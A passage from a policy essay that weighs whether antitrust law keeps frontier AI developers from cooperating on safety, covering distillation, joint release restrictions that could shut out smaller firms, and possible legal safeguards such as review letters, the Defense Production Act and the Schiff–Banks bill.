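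The best evidence that antitrust concerns have discouraged cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He testified that these concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it. The members would benefit from legal protection, but his claim is specific, and they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this subject.

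Other evidence is weaker. The Just Security article reports that developers' employees often blame company lawyers in off-the-record discussions, but the institute behind the article developed an early version of the Schiff–Banks proposal. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 joint evaluation to public models because of antitrust concerns, but they may also have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret.

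None of these accounts includes a project that rivals agreed on and then abandoned for antitrust reasons. Companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so such cases could exist. A developer could test whether antitrust law is the obstacle by taking a written proposal to Woodward. If he approved it and the companies still didn't cooperate, antitrust would be a less convincing explanation.

### When shared caution shuts out others

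Just Security suggests that American developers might need to coordinate limited releases. If only one developer restricts access to a new model, Chinese companies can distil another developer's similar model instead. But a joint restriction could harm smaller American companies.

Suppose two companies sell security software, and only one gets early access to an AI model that finds security flaws. If each AI developer chooses its own partners, the excluded company can apply to another developer. If all the developers use the same list of partners, it has nowhere else to apply and may lose customers for months. The developers might have a sound safety reason to exclude it, or they might prefer partners that buy more from them.

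It also matters who belongs to the groups that set the rules. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a club with membership rules "drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has an obvious national interest, but a small American developer could make the same complaint.

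The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use an antitrust exemption to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The releases would give smaller companies something in return for the leaders' cooperation. The evaluations would be very important because the releases could not be undone.

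### Possible safeguards

| Safeguard | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **General guidance** | Shows what federal authorities are likely to accept | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| **Review letter** | An answer about one specific plan | Often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
| **Government-run talks** | Officials can watch for deals on prices or launch dates | No immunity unless a statute provides it |
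| **Narrow statute** | A defence in court, including against private plaintiffs | Congress has to define the protected risks well |
| **Legal duty to pause** | Companies follow the law instead of an agreement | Government has to choose the danger thresholds |
| **Open membership** | Smaller rivals can take part | More members mean more chances of a leak |

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Review letters can be quick. In 2020 antitrust authorities promised answers within seven days to companies that wanted to cooperate on the pandemic response.

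The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that stay within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020, but the government would have to decide whether a pause in AI development fits the act's purpose.

The Schiff–Banks bill would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and the loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Suppose two developers find that their new models give dangerous biological advice and agree to delay both for 60 days. They would have to notify the Justice Department first. If customers sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was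 likely to make the danger worse.

The requirement that safety be the only purpose would exclude many disguised cartels, but it could also expose honest companies to lawsuits. In the earlier example, waiting six months let each developer put off $3 billion of spending, and a plaintiff could argue that this was a second motive. The developers would have a better defence if they had set the danger threshold before anyone knew whose model would cross it and an outside evaluator decided when the delay ended.

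Open membership suits some kinds of cooperation better than others. A forum could send warnings about suspicious accounts to every developer that agreed to protect the information. It would need more care with an unrepaired flaw, because one careless member could reveal it to attackers. It could first tell the companies whose products have the flaw, whatever their size, and publish the details once those companies had fixed it.
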